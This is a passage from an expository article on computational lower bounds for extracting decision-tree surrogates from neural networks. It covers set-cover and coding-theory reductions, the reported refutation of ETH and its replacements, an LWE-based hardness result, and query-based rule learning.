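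The algorithm is unsuitable for most audits because it needs a perfect fit. Suppose the bank's network follows the checklist except for 2% of applicants. Because of those exceptions, many groups never have a single label, so Find fails at rank 1 and continues to higher ranks, where it may return a huge tree that memorizes the exceptions. Changing step 1 to allow 2% errors does not help, because step 4 is then no longer justified. A tree that makes no errors on S makes none on any part of S, but a tree with 2% errors on S may make all of them in a group that contains 5% of the examples, where its error rate is 40%. Failure in one group therefore no longer proves anything about S as a whole, and choosing the wrong feature early can add errors that no later step removes.

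Blanc and colleagues think the limitation is probably inherent in the method, because its analysis depends on finding a tree that fits noiseless examples. If no small tree matches the network exactly, the auditor has to use the exhaustive search, which takes m·n^d steps. Even in the realizable case, the 1989 running time is still the best known for arbitrary distributions, and Koch gives conditional evidence that the exponent cannot be reduced much.

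## Lower bounds when the network's weights are known

The searches described so far use the network only as a source of labels. An auditor who holds the weights knows exactly how the network computes every decision, and she might hope to derive a small tree from them directly. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2022), in *Superpolynomial lower bounds for decision tree learning and testing*, studied whether any fast method could do this for every network. They call the problem *DT-Construction*. The auditor receives:

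- a circuit that computes the network's decision f from n yes-or-no features;
- a generator for the distribution D, which is a program that turns random bits into inputs drawn from D;
- a size s and an error ε, with the promise that some tree with s leaves matches f exactly on D.

She must produce a tree whose error on D is at most ε. The tree may have more than s leaves.

A circuit is a diagram of simple logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT. Computers do all their arithmetic with such gates, so anyone who has the weights can write the network as a circuit. Koch and colleagues say the application they have in mind is turning an already trained network into a tree. Their problem is easier for the auditor than most real audits, because she also has a program for D instead of a file of past applicants, and she works in the realizable case. A lower bound for this problem therefore also applies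 to those audits.

The promise covers only inputs that D can produce. The network's output on all other inputs is unrestricted, and the hardness proofs rely on this.

### From set cover to trees

Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that one version of learning a decision tree with perfect accuracy is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP). Koch and colleagues trace the connection between trees and *set cover* to that paper. The set-cover problem is to choose as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every element.

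Suppose a bank needs translators for six languages and has four candidates. A 1 means that the candidate speaks the language.

| Language | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bengali | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Czech | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dutch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Estonian | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Finnish | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ana and Ben together speak all six languages. A greedy manager would hire Cleo first, because she speaks four of them, and would then need two more people for Arabic and Dutch.

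This becomes a tree-learning problem if each row is read as a loan application with four yes-or-no features. The network approves all six applications and refuses a seventh, which has a 0 for every feature. The distribution D produces the all-zero application half the time and each of the others with probability 1/12. A tree with three leaves matches the network perfectly. It approves if Ana's feature is 1, approves if Ana's is 0 and Ben's is 1, and refuses otherwise.

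Conversely, every accurate tree contains a cover. A tree with error below 1/12 must classify all seven applications correctly. For the all-zero application, the answer to every question is "no", and its path ends at a leaf marked "refuse". If the questions on that path were only about Cleo and Dev, both answers would also be "no" for the Arabic application, which would reach the same leaf and be wrongly refused. The path must therefore include a question about at least one speaker of every language, so its features form a cover. Finding the shallowest accurate tree thus gives the smallest cover, and set cover is NP-hard.

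Full knowledge of the network does not help here. Even if the auditor can easily see that the network's rule is "approve if any feature is 1", it is hard to find which few features are enough to decide the applications that D produces.

### Making small differences large

The translator example rules out only fast algorithms that return the smallest tree. Set cover has a fast approximation, the greedy method, whose cover is at most about ln N times the size of the smallest, where N is the number of sets and elements together. An auditor who could accept a somewhat larger tree might therefore avoid this difficulty. Early proofs also left that possibility open. Pitt and Valiant's 1988 proof applied to learners that had to match the size s exactly, and a later proof by Hancock, Jiang, Li and Tromp applied to learners whose trees could be only slightly larger. *The Complexity of Properly Learning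 Simple Concept Classes* (Alekhnovich, Braverman and colleagues, 2007) removed the limit on size.

Their method replaces each feature with a block of ℓ new ones. The block's *exclusive-or*, which is 1 if an odd number of its bits are 1, takes the place of the old feature. To draw an input, the generator draws an old application and fills each block with random bits that have the right exclusive-or. Seeing all but one of the bits in a block reveals nothing about the old feature.

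With ℓ = 3, the tree for Ana and Ben first tests Ana's three bits. Four of the eight outcomes are odd and lead to approval. The other four each lead to tests of Ben's three bits, which end in eight leaves, so the tree has 4 + 4 × 8 = 36 leaves instead of 3. The greedy manager's cover of three translators would give a tree with 148 leaves. Adding a third translator now multiplies the size by about four, whereas before the change it added only one leaf.

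A cover of k sets gives a tree with at most 2^(kℓ) leaves. Koch and colleagues proved that if the smallest cover has K sets, every tree with fewer than 2^(Kℓ/8) leaves has error at least 1/(4N). For k = 2, K = 32 and ℓ = 10, these sizes are about a million leaves and about a trillion. An algorithm that stops after fewer than a trillion steps cannot write down a tree of the larger size. One can therefore run a fast tree learner, measure its tree's error on fresh samples from the generator, and conclude from a small error that a small cover exists.

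The proof converts a small tree for the new problem into a shallow tree for the old one:

1. An input reaches a given leaf at depth w with probability at most 2^(−w/2), because the bits in an incomplete block behave like coin flips. A tree with s leaves therefore asks at most 2·log₂ s questions on average.
2. Each block has ℓ positions, and at least one position gets no more than 1/ℓ of the questions. Fix the bits at all the other positions at random. Every remaining bit now determines the exclusive-or of its block, so a question about it is a question about the old feature.
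3. For some choice of the fixed bits, this leaves a tree for the old problem with at most twice the error and an average depth of at most 4·log₂ s / ℓ.
4. Half of the old inputs are all-zero applications, and an accurate tree asks at least K questions about those. The average depth is therefore at least K/2, which gives log₂ s ≥ Kℓ/8.

Koch and colleagues combined this with a known result on how hard it is to approximate set cover. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, they concluded that DT-Construction with s = n and ε = 1/n takes at least roughly n^(c·log log s) steps, for some constant c > 0. The best algorithm, by Ehrenfeucht and Haussler, takes n^O(log s). With n = s = 100 and all constants set to 1, these expressions come to about 300,000 and 20 trillion, so the bound left a wide gap even when it was new. The bound also holds for a network that depends on only log s features on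 D, and for an auditor who returns a list of rules of the form "approve if all of these conditions hold" instead of a tree.

### Why depth stays in the exponent

Exhaustive search for a tree of depth d takes about m·n^d steps on m examples with n features. Auditors would benefit greatly from an algorithm whose running time depended on d only through a factor that did not involve m or n. For instance, with 100 features and 200,000 examples, an algorithm that took m·2^d·n² steps would finish depth 6 in about two minutes instead of six years.

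*Parameterized complexity* studies when such a separation is possible. A problem with a parameter k is *fixed-parameter tractable*, or in the class FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time F(k)·n^c for some computable function F and constant c. The standard example of a problem that seems to lie outside FPT is finding a *clique*, a set of k points in a graph that are all joined to one another by lines. This problem is complete for the class W[1], and most researchers believe that FPT ≠ W[1]. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, compares the role of this assumption in parameterized complexity to that of P ≠ NP.

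Alekhnovich and colleagues worked with *hitting set*, which is set cover with the roles of sets and elements exchanged. It is complete for W[2], a class that contains W[1]. The translator reduction preserves the parameter because a cover of k sets exists exactly when a tree of depth k matches the network. An algorithm that quickly finds trees of a given depth would therefore solve set cover equally quickly. So if FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm can find a nearly perfect tree of depth d in time F(d)·n^c for every network and distribution.

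Koch and colleagues also give a sharper bound for juntas. If FPT ≠ W[1] holds for randomized algorithms too, no algorithm given the circuit and the generator of a k-junta can return an accurate k-junta in time n^o(k), where the exponent grows more slowly than k. The translator reduction extends this bound to trees of depth d. An auditor who requires the smallest possible depth and almost perfect fidelity can therefore reduce the exponent in n^d by at most a constant factor, whether or not she has the weights.

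In the other direction, Alekhnovich and colleagues showed that a good approximation algorithm for hitting set would give a good learner for juntas. If the network computes a k-junta, any two sampled applications that receive different decisions must differ in at least one of the k relevant features. Choosing a few features that distinguish all such pairs is a hitting-set problem.

### Trees barely better than a coin flip

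The set-cover bounds do not rule out a fast algorithm for finding trees with 95% fidelity, which many auditors would accept. With n = 100 and ε = 1/n, the bounds apply only to trees with at least 99% fidelity. They are limited to such high fidelity because a tree that overlooks one language out of thousands is wrong on very few inputs.

In *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) proved a bound for far less accurate trees. They started from the *nearest codeword problem*, which comes from telecommunications. A sender transmits a *codeword*, a string of bits from a fixed list. The list is a linear code, meaning that the exclusive-or of any two codewords is also a codeword. Noise flips some of the bits, and the receiver must decide whether any codeword differs from the received string in at most k places.

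The simplest code repeats one bit five times, so the codewords are 00000 and 11111. Suppose the receiver gets 00111. The nearest codeword is 11111, which differs from it in the first two places.

The corresponding audit has five features, and the network computes the exclusive-or (⊕) of those where the received string has a 1, here x₃, x₄ and x₅. D is uniform over the inputs that share an even number of 1s with each codeword, which here are the 16 inputs with an even number of 1s. The exclusive-or of all five features is 0 on these inputs, so x₃ ⊕ x₄ ⊕ x₅ always equals x₁ ⊕ x₂. A tree with four leaves that tests x₁ and x₂ therefore matches the network exactly on D, and these two features are the places where noise flipped a bit. In the same way, any codeword that differs from the received string in at most k places gives a perfect tree of depth k.

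If no codeword is close, every shallow tree is right exactly half the time. No codeword lies within one place of 00111, and every tree with a single question agrees with the network on exactly 8 of the 16 inputs. A tree that asks about x₁, for example, is right only when x₂ is 0. On a distribution like this one, the exclusive-or of any set of features matches the network either always or exactly half the time. A tree of depth r can be written as a weighted sum of such exclusive-ors, each over at most r features, so if none of them always matches the network, the tree is right exactly half the time. If an algorithm finds a shallow tree even slightly more accurate than that, a close codeword must exist.

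When the number of leaves is limited instead of the depth, the proof again replaces features with blocks. It shows that, unless FPT = W[1] for randomized algorithms, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find a tree with accuracy 1/2 + 1/poly(n), where poly(n) is any fixed power of n, even if a tree with n leaves fits perfectly. In the worst case, a network might have a perfect surrogate with 100 leaves while every fast method returns trees no better than guessing. The result also answers Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's 1989 question of whether trees of polynomial size can be learned in polynomial time.

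Koch and colleagues state the theorem for learners that see random examples and note that it does not apply to learners with queries. The latter are normally promised that the target matches a small tree on every input, but an auditor is promised this only on D. In the construction above, the auditor can know the network's entire formula, which is the exclusive-or of the features marked in the received string. She still has to solve the decoding problem of finding a shorter formula that agrees with it on D.

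The same reduction shows that any learner that improved the exponent in n^O(log s) to o(log s), even for barely accurate trees, could be used to find codewords at most about log n times farther away than the nearest one. The best current approximation guarantees only a factor of about n/log n. This could mean that Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm is close to optimal, or that tree learning offers a new way to decode. Koch and colleagues report no consensus on which is right.

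They also point out that all existing lower bounds for learners that must return a tree are limited because they rely on a worst-case distribution. A bank's applicants, for example, are not spread evenly over the inputs that share an even number of 1s with every codeword, so a fast method may still exist for them.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

Ruling out polynomial time leaves open how much more time an auditor needs. Proving a specific rate, such as n^(log log s), requires a specific assumption about another problem, usually *3-SAT*. A 3-SAT formula has v yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses, each with at most three variables, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause. Trying all assignments takes about 2^v steps.

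Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH) in 1999. It holds that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cv) steps on formulas with v variables. A stronger version, SETH, holds that the corresponding constant for k-SAT approaches 1 as the clause length k grows.

Both are false. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves the problem for clauses of any fixed length and also counts the satisfying assignments. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time as 2^O(v·log log v/√(log v)), times a polynomial in the number of variables and clauses. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of v, which contradicts ETH. OpenAI also published a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. Anthropic released its own refutation, with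 a computer-checked proof, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's two methods with a small example. The formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃)" has five satisfying assignments. Its clauses cannot be counted separately because they share x₂. The method replaces x₂ in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T)·x₂ + T·x₃, where T can vary, and writes each clause as a polynomial that equals 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it does not. The sum over all eight assignments becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only x₃, so the formula splits into two independent parts, with 3 × 1 = 3 satisfying assignments. This value and the slope of the line, −2, give the count at T = 0, which is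 5. The full method does this for large formulas, where it has to balance the computation needed to count within each part against that needed to handle the remaining links and compute the slopes.

None of this makes an audit faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the paper's own parameters to calculate how large a formula must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every assignment. The version with the best bound needs at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits, whereas the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. The version in the main text needs 2^(10^10) variables. Dias and Lima instead calculated how large a formula must be before the proven running time falls below 2^v. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the number of variables and clauses would have more than a billion binary digits.

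### Bounds by assumption

The bounds that relied on ETH no longer have proofs, but they may still be true, as Computational Complexity points out about ETH's consequences in general. Nobody has used the refutation to find a faster tree learner.

Some lower bounds that the new algorithms seem to invalidate still hold, because "subexponential" has two meanings. It can mean time 2^o(v), where the exponent grows more slowly than v, or time 2^(v^λ) for some fixed λ < 1, which is much faster. The new algorithms achieve only the first, because their exponent grows as v·log log v/√(log v), which eventually exceeds v^λ for every fixed λ < 1. The bound of Alekhnovich and colleagues still holds because it assumes only that no randomized algorithm solves SAT, with clauses of any length, in time 2^(v^λ) for any λ < 1. Koch and colleagues described this assumption in 2022 as ruling out "randomized subexponential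 time" and in 2024 listed it under ETH, so a reader who relied on those summaries would wrongly discard the bound.

The table lists the main results on learning trees and juntas. "Error 1/poly(n)" means that the bound concerns nearly perfect trees.

| Assumption | What it rules out | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Shrinking a given decision tree to its smallest size, or near it, in polynomial time | *Superconstant Inapproximability* | Standing |
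| No fast randomized algorithm for SAT | Polynomial time, output of exactly size s, error 1/poly(n) | Pitt and Valiant | Standing |
| No randomized quasipolynomial algorithm for SAT | Polynomial time, output only slightly larger than s, error 1/poly(n) | Hancock and colleagues | Standing |
| No randomized 2^(v^λ) algorithm for SAT | Polynomial time, output of any size, error 1/poly(n) | Alekhnovich and colleagues | Standing |
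| FPT ≠ W[1] | Polynomial time, output of any size, accuracy 1/2 + 1/poly(n) | Koch and colleagues, 2024 | Standing |
| FPT ≠ W[1] | Time n^o(k) for k-juntas | Koch and colleagues, 2022 | Standing |
| Lattice problems are hard | Polynomial time from random examples, even for improper learners | Vardi | Standing |
| Set-cover conjecture | Time n^o(log s), output of any size | Koch and colleagues, 2022 | Standing, with less support |
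| ETH | Deciding in time exp(d^c), for some c > 0, whether a depth-d tree fits | Koch and colleagues, 2022 | Restatable |
| ETH | Time n^((log n)^δ), output of polynomial size | Koch and colleagues, 2024 | Fallen, perhaps restatable |
| ETH | Time about n^(log log s), output of any size | Koch and colleagues, 2022 | Fallen |
| ETH | Time n^o(log s), output of size s | Koch and colleagues, 2022 | Fallen |
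| SETH | Time n^(k−λ) for k-juntas, for any λ > 0 | Koch and colleagues, 2022 | Fallen |
| Gap-ETH | Time n^o(log n), output of polynomial size | Koch and colleagues, 2024 | Fallen |

The first row concerns a network that is already a decision tree. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* credits Zantema and Bodlaender with proving that shrinking such a tree is NP-hard, and Sieling with proving that approximating the smallest size is also NP-hard. The paper extends the result to trees that need only agree with the original on most of a given set of inputs. *Quasipolynomial* time, in the third row, is 2 raised to a power of log v. Gap-ETH, in the last row, is the assumption that it takes exponential time even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a fixed share of the clauses. An algorithm that solves 3-SAT can also make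 this distinction, so the refutation of ETH also refuted Gap-ETH.

### What can replace ETH

In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the *Satisfiability Hypothesis* (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt formulated in 1990. Under SH, no algorithm solves SAT on inputs of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict SH. Brunner and colleagues proved that SH is equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT with the number of variables, v, in place of L. They also proved the equivalence for randomized algorithms, which matters here because tree learners use random samples.

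They also give a condition for restating old bounds. Suppose a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with q variables and clauses into a problem of size N, with N at most about q^b. Then, under SH, no algorithm solves that problem in time 2^(N^(1/b−ε)). The reduction may take more than polynomial time, up to 2^O(q^α) for some fixed α below 1.

The bound on deciding whether a tree of depth d exists passes this test. It applies to distinguishing networks that some depth-d tree matches from networks on which every such tree is wrong almost half the time. The proof reduces 3-SAT to this problem through set cover in polynomial time. SH makes the exponent c in exp(d^c) slightly smaller, but the original theorem did not specify c, so the restated bound has the same form.

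If SH is true, the bound n^(log log s) cannot pass the test. The bound relies on set-cover instances in which k, the number of sets in the cover, grows no faster than log log N. Trying every choice of k sets solves such an instance in about N^k steps. If a reduction from 3-SAT took only 2^(q^α) steps, N could be no larger than 2^(q^α), and trying every choice would solve 3-SAT in about 2^(k·q^α) steps. Because k is so small, this would contradict SH, so any reduction to these instances must take too long for the test. The bound that allows only outputs of size s uses the same instances and fails for the same reason.

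This objection does not apply to the 2024 bound of n^((log n)^δ), because the corresponding k can be as large as a power of log n. That bound could be restated if the reductions behind it also stay within the time limit. The Gap-ETH bound could be restated only in a weaker form, because SH loses a small power in the exponent and so cannot yield the full rate n^Ω(log n).

The strongest remaining result, about trees barely better than a coin flip, assumes FPT ≠ W[1]. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], but as Molter explains, no one has shown the converse, so the refutation of ETH removed one argument for FPT ≠ W[1] without disproving it. Molter also shows that FPT ≠ W[1] can replace ETH in many lower bounds for graph problems, sometimes with the same exponent.

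The set-cover conjecture, which researchers had studied before Koch and colleagues used it in 2022, would give the most precise answer. It states that when k is at most N^α, for some constant α < 1, no algorithm can tell in time N^o(k) whether a cover of k sets exists or every cover is larger by a factor close to ln N. If this is true, DT-Construction takes n^Ω(log s) steps, and the 1989 algorithm is optimal apart from the constant in its exponent.

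*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists a version of set cover among the problems that the new 3-SAT algorithms speed up. This is consistent with the conjecture, because when k is at most N^α, trying every choice of k sets takes at most 2^(N^α·log N) steps. For large N, that is already faster than an algorithm whose exponent is only slightly smaller than N. But Koch and colleagues cited lower bounds derived from ETH as evidence for the conjecture and thought ETH might imply it. Without that evidence, the case for the conjecture is weaker than it was in 2022.

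## A lower bound from lattice cryptography

The set-cover and decoding proofs apply only to learners that return a tree. An auditor might therefore first fit any model that predicts the network well, such as a second network, and then look for a small tree that imitates that model. A lower bound against improper learners rules out this approach because it shows that even predicting the network is hard.

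Such bounds need stronger assumptions. Servedio explains that proofs about a required output format can rest on assumptions like P ≠ NP, which concern the hardest instances of a problem, while proofs that cover every output format also assume that randomly drawn instances are hard, as cryptographers do. Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and Avi Wigderson proved such a bound in 2010 for juntas on log n of n features, and so also for trees whose size is polynomial in n. Their proof rests on two assumptions they introduced. One is related to the difficulty of finding an unusually dense region planted in a random hypergraph, a graph whose lines can join more than two points. The other is that some pseudorandom generators compute each output bit from only a few input bits.

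Servedio and other researchers continued to list the question as open under more common assumptions. Vardi answered it in November 2026 with a proof based on *learning with errors* (LWE). The proof does not use ETH, so the refutation of ETH does not affect it.

### Learning with errors

In LWE, someone has a secret list of numbers and publishes equations about them, each with a small error. The task is to recover the secret. In the following toy example, the secret is the pair 23 and 71, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits, so 3,471 becomes 71.

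| Coefficients | Exact sum | Error | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 45 | 71 | +1 | 72 |
| 38, 9 | 13 | −2 | 11 |
| 61, 80 | 83 | +1 | 84 |
| 5, 33 | 58 | −1 | 57 |

The first exact sum is 12 × 23 + 45 × 71 = 3,471, which reduces to 71. The public sees only the coefficients and the published values.

Without the errors, anyone could find the secret by eliminating one unknown at a time, as in school algebra. But elimination multiplies and adds the equations, which makes the errors grow until they obscure the answer. Trying all 10,000 possible secrets still works in the toy example, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the secret. *TAPAS* (2025), a collection of LWE datasets, notes that under certain conditions no known algorithm, classical or quantum, recovers the secret in polynomial time.

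Vardi uses the *decision* version of LWE, in which the task is only to tell whether the published values come from a secret or are random. In his version, the secret has length h, all numbers run from 0 to h² − 1, the errors are of order √h, and there are about 2h·log₂ h equations.

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Lin and Vasudevan (2026) recount in *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* that Oded Regev introduced LWE together with a reduction from lattice problems. Under this reduction, a fast algorithm for random LWE instances would give a fast quantum algorithm for even the hardest instances of certain lattice problems, such as estimating the smallest distance between points in a lattice.

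### Regev encryption

Regev also used LWE to build an encryption scheme, with the published table as the public key. To encrypt one bit, the sender adds up a random set of rows. Adding rows 1 and 3 gives the coefficients 73 and 25 (from 125) and the value 56 (from 156). To send a 0, she leaves the value alone. To send a 1, she adds 50, half of the range, so 56 becomes 6 and the encrypted message is (73, 25, 6).

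The recipient uses the secret to compute 73 × 23 + 25 × 71 = 3,454, which is 54 modulo 100. Subtracting this from 6 gives −48, or 52 modulo 100. The bits 0 and 1 are encoded as 0 and 50, and 52 is much closer to 50, so the bit is 1. The extra 2 is the sum of the errors in rows 1 and 3. Decryption works as long as the errors in the selected rows add up to much less than a quarter of the range. Vardi shows that, for all but a tiny share of keys, this sum stays below an eighth of the range for every possible selection of rows.

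The recipient's rule takes a message and returns a bit, so one can try to learn it from examples. Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov had already used this idea in 2009 to show that certain combinations of linear rules are hard to learn. Anyone with the public key can produce labeled examples by choosing random bits, encrypting them and recording each message with its bit. But the rule depends on every number in the message, so it is not a shallow tree.

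### Turning decryption into a shallow tree

Vardi makes the rule shallow by rewriting the messages. The recipient needs the product of 73 and her first secret number. The sender does not know that number, but she can list the product for every possible value: 0, 73, 46, 19 and so on, up to 73 × 99. She makes a similar table for 25. The rewritten message has 201 numbers, 100 in each table and the final 6. To decrypt it, the recipient reads three of them: entry 23 of the first table (79), entry 71 of the second (75), and the 6. Her secret numbers determine these positions, so they are the same in every message.

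A longer secret would require more tables. The sender can use fewer tables by dividing the secret into blocks and listing every possible value of each block. If the secret has ten numbers, ten separate tables have 1,000 entries in total, and the recipient reads ten of them. With two blocks of five numbers, she reads only two entries, but each table has 10 billion entries. Reading fewer features therefore requires a much longer input.

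Rounding further reduces the number of relevant features. In the toy example, the sender can drop the last digit of every number, which turns 6, 79 and 75 into 0, 7 and 7. The recipient computes 0 − 7 − 7 = −14, which is 6 modulo 10. A 0 bit now corresponds to 0 and a 1 bit to 5, and 6 is closer to 5, so she still gets a 1. With this key, rounding and errors together shift the result by at most 20 on the original scale, and only a shift of at least 25 could change the answer. Vardi rounds in binary and, with J blocks, keeps about log(64J) bits of each number instead of all 2·log h. This rounding shifts the result by less than 1/32 of the range.

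If each remaining digit becomes four yes-or-no features, the toy message has 804 features. Decryption depends on only 12 of them, so it is a 12-junta and a tree of depth 12 computes it exactly. In audit terms, the network is the decryption rule, D is the distribution of rewritten messages, and a surrogate with fidelity 1 exists. The recipient could write this tree down immediately.

### From a fast learner to a broken code

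Suppose a fast algorithm can learn such juntas from random examples. An attacker who wants to solve the decision version of LWE receives a table of coefficients and values and does the following.

1. She treats the table as a public key, encrypts many random bits with it, rewrites the messages, and gives them to the learner along with the bits.
2. She encrypts one more random bit and has the learner's hypothesis predict it.
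3. If the prediction is correct, she answers that the table comes from a secret. Otherwise she answers that it is random.

If the table comes from a secret, a junta fits all the examples. A learner with ε = δ = 0.1 then has a 90% chance of finding a hypothesis that is right at least 90% of the time, so its prediction is correct with probability at least about 0.81. If the values are random, the sum of a random set of rows is almost perfectly random. The encrypted message then carries almost no information about the bit, and every hypothesis is right about half the time, however long the learner ran. The attacker's chance of answering "from a secret" therefore differs by at least 0.3 between the two cases. Under Vardi's assumptions, a fast algorithm can achieve a difference of at most 0.1.

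The attacker uses only the hypothesis's prediction, not its form, so the bound covers improper learners. Extra examples do not help the learner, because anyone with the public key can generate as many as they like.

### The two theorems

Vardi proves two theorems, each under a different assumption about the time needed to solve the decision version of LWE. The table gives the results for a learner with n features.

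| | Stronger assumption | Weaker assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm solves LWE in time | 2^o(h) | 2^O(h^β), for one fixed β between 1/2 and 1 |
| No polynomial-time learner for k-juntas if k grows | faster than log log n · log log log n | at least as fast as (log n)^(1/β − 1) · (log log n)² |
| No learner for k-juntas in time | n^o(k / (log k · log log n)) | 2^O((k·log n / (log k · log log n))^β) |
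| No learner for trees with n leaves in time | n^o(log n / (log log n)²) | 2^O((log n / log log n)^(2β)) |

The third row applies when k exceeds the threshold in the second row, is at most of order log n, and grows without sudden jumps. All the bounds hold for distribution-free learning from random examples in the realizable case. They also hold for learners whose accuracy is only slightly better than chance, 1/2 + 1/poly(n), because boosting can combine many weak hypotheses into an accurate one.

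The double logarithm comes from the size of the tables. A learner that is polynomial in n contradicts the stronger assumption only if n is 2^o(h), so log n must grow a little more slowly than h. Tables of that size can handle blocks of about log n/(4·log h) secret numbers, so there are slightly more than log h blocks. Since log h is then about log log n, the recipient reads slightly more than log log n entries, each with about log log log n bits.

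For trees with n leaves, Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm takes n^O(log n) steps. Under the stronger assumption, no algorithm can improve that exponent by more than a factor of about (log log n)², even if it is allowed to return something other than a tree. The weaker assumption still rules out polynomial-time algorithms. With β = 2/3, for example, it rules them out for juntas on about √(log n)·(log log n)² features.

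### What the bounds mean for depth

A tree of depth k can compute any k-junta by testing each relevant feature, so the bounds for k-juntas also apply to trees of depth k. Exhaustive search over trees of depth d takes m·n^d steps. For d from slightly above log log n · log log log n up to log n, the stronger assumption implies that no learner that uses random examples can reduce the exponent d by more than a factor of about log d · log log n.

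The bound rules out little at the sizes auditors work with. For a million features and depth 20, that factor is about 19, so with all constants set to 1 the bound excludes only running times below roughly n^1.1. According to Vardi's formulas, the construction needs at least 2 billion features and a tree of depth 7,695 for a secret of 512 numbers, a realistic length in practice. With 100 features, the secret can contain only two numbers between 0 and 3, which is easy to guess. The theorems explain why no one has found an algorithm that is fast for every network as n grows, but they don't show that the search is hard for a bank with 100 features.

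The bounds do not apply to constant depth, where exhaustive search already takes polynomial time. They also do not settle the case of uniformly random inputs, which the rewritten messages do not resemble. In the toy example, only a million of the 2^804 possible inputs can be messages, because three two-digit numbers determine all the tables.

The bounds also do not apply to an auditor who can make queries in the realizable case, who can learn k-juntas in polynomial time if k is at most log n. Vardi's attacker could not answer such queries without the secret, because she knows only the bits she encrypted herself. However, the bound does extend to agnostic learners with queries.

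Vardi asks whether the result under the stronger assumption extends to juntas on O(log log n) features, or to trees whose number of leaves is a fixed power of log n. A bolder version is whether k-juntas are hard to learn whenever k grows with n, however slowly. He also asks whether the remaining gap to the n^O(k) algorithm can be narrowed and whether similar bounds hold for uniformly random inputs. He writes that AI tools, mainly OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, helped develop the results, find related literature and draft the paper. He reviewed, verified and revised their output and takes responsibility for it.

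### Recent attacks on lattice problems

The stronger assumption is similar to ETH in that even a slight improvement on exponential time would refute it. An LWE algorithm with a running time like the one Brunner and colleagues give for the new 3-SAT algorithms would refute Vardi's stronger assumption but not the weaker one.

Such algorithms already exist for LWE with smaller errors. Lin and Vasudevan proved that one such algorithm runs in time 2^O(h/ln ln h), but only if the errors grow more slowly than any fixed power of h, and Vardi's errors are on the order of √h. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, obtained a similar running time for larger errors, but only when the range of the numbers grows faster than any polynomial, and Vardi's range is h². Extending these methods to Vardi's parameters with the same running time would refute the stronger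 assumption but not the weaker one.

LWE also matters for internet security. Several of the *post-quantum* standards from NIST, the US standards institute, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, use lattices with a repeating algebraic structure that makes encryption more efficient. One of them, ML-KEM, relies on Module-LWE, a version of LWE with this structure, for its security. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, but that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected because they rely on different mathematics.

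Anthropic had separately found a quantum algorithm for some structured lattice problems, including some versions of Module-LWE. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the algorithm runs in quasipolynomial time but would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest version of ML-KEM. Vardi's assumptions concern classical algorithms and LWE without such structure. Anthropic told the group that it had found no better attack, classical or quantum, on unstructured lattice systems.

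## Finding the smallest tree by querying the network

Vardi's bound for the realizable case does not cover an auditor who can run the network on applications she makes up. Because she may query any input, she needs a stronger promise than before, namely that some small tree matches the network on every input, including those that D never produces. Under this promise, she can learn in polynomial time what the network does, whatever the distribution, but finding the smallest tree that does the same is still NP-hard.

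### Lists of rules instead of a tree

Suppose first that the network is *monotone*: improving one feature of an application never turns an approval into a refusal. The loan tree has this property if the better values are no missed payment, low debt, two years in the job and owning a home. The auditor takes an approved application and worsens its features one at a time. She runs the network after each change and undoes the change if the network refuses. The good values that survive form a rule. She then looks for an approved application that her rules do not cover yet, and repeats the procedure. The loan tree yields three rules, each after about 100 queries. They approve an applicant who has

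- no missed payment and low debt, or
- low debt and two years in the job, or
- no missed payment and a home.

Valiant's 1984 paper already contained such an algorithm. For a monotone tree with s leaves, it returns at most s rules.

The network that approves applicants with a home or a guarantor, but not both, is not monotone, because a guarantor helps some applicants and harms others. Nader Bshouty solved the general case in *Exact Learning via the Monotone Theory* (1993). His method uses several refused applications as reference points. For each one, the auditor treats every value that differs from the reference application as the better one and collects rules as before. If the reference application lists neither a home nor a guarantor, the rules are "has a home" and "has a guarantor". This list also accepts applicants with both, whom the network refuses. If the reference application lists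 both, the rules are "has no home" and "has no guarantor". Anyone who satisfies at least one rule on each list has either a home or a guarantor but not both, so the two lists together describe the network.

The full algorithm goes as follows:

1. Start with no lists, and approve everyone.
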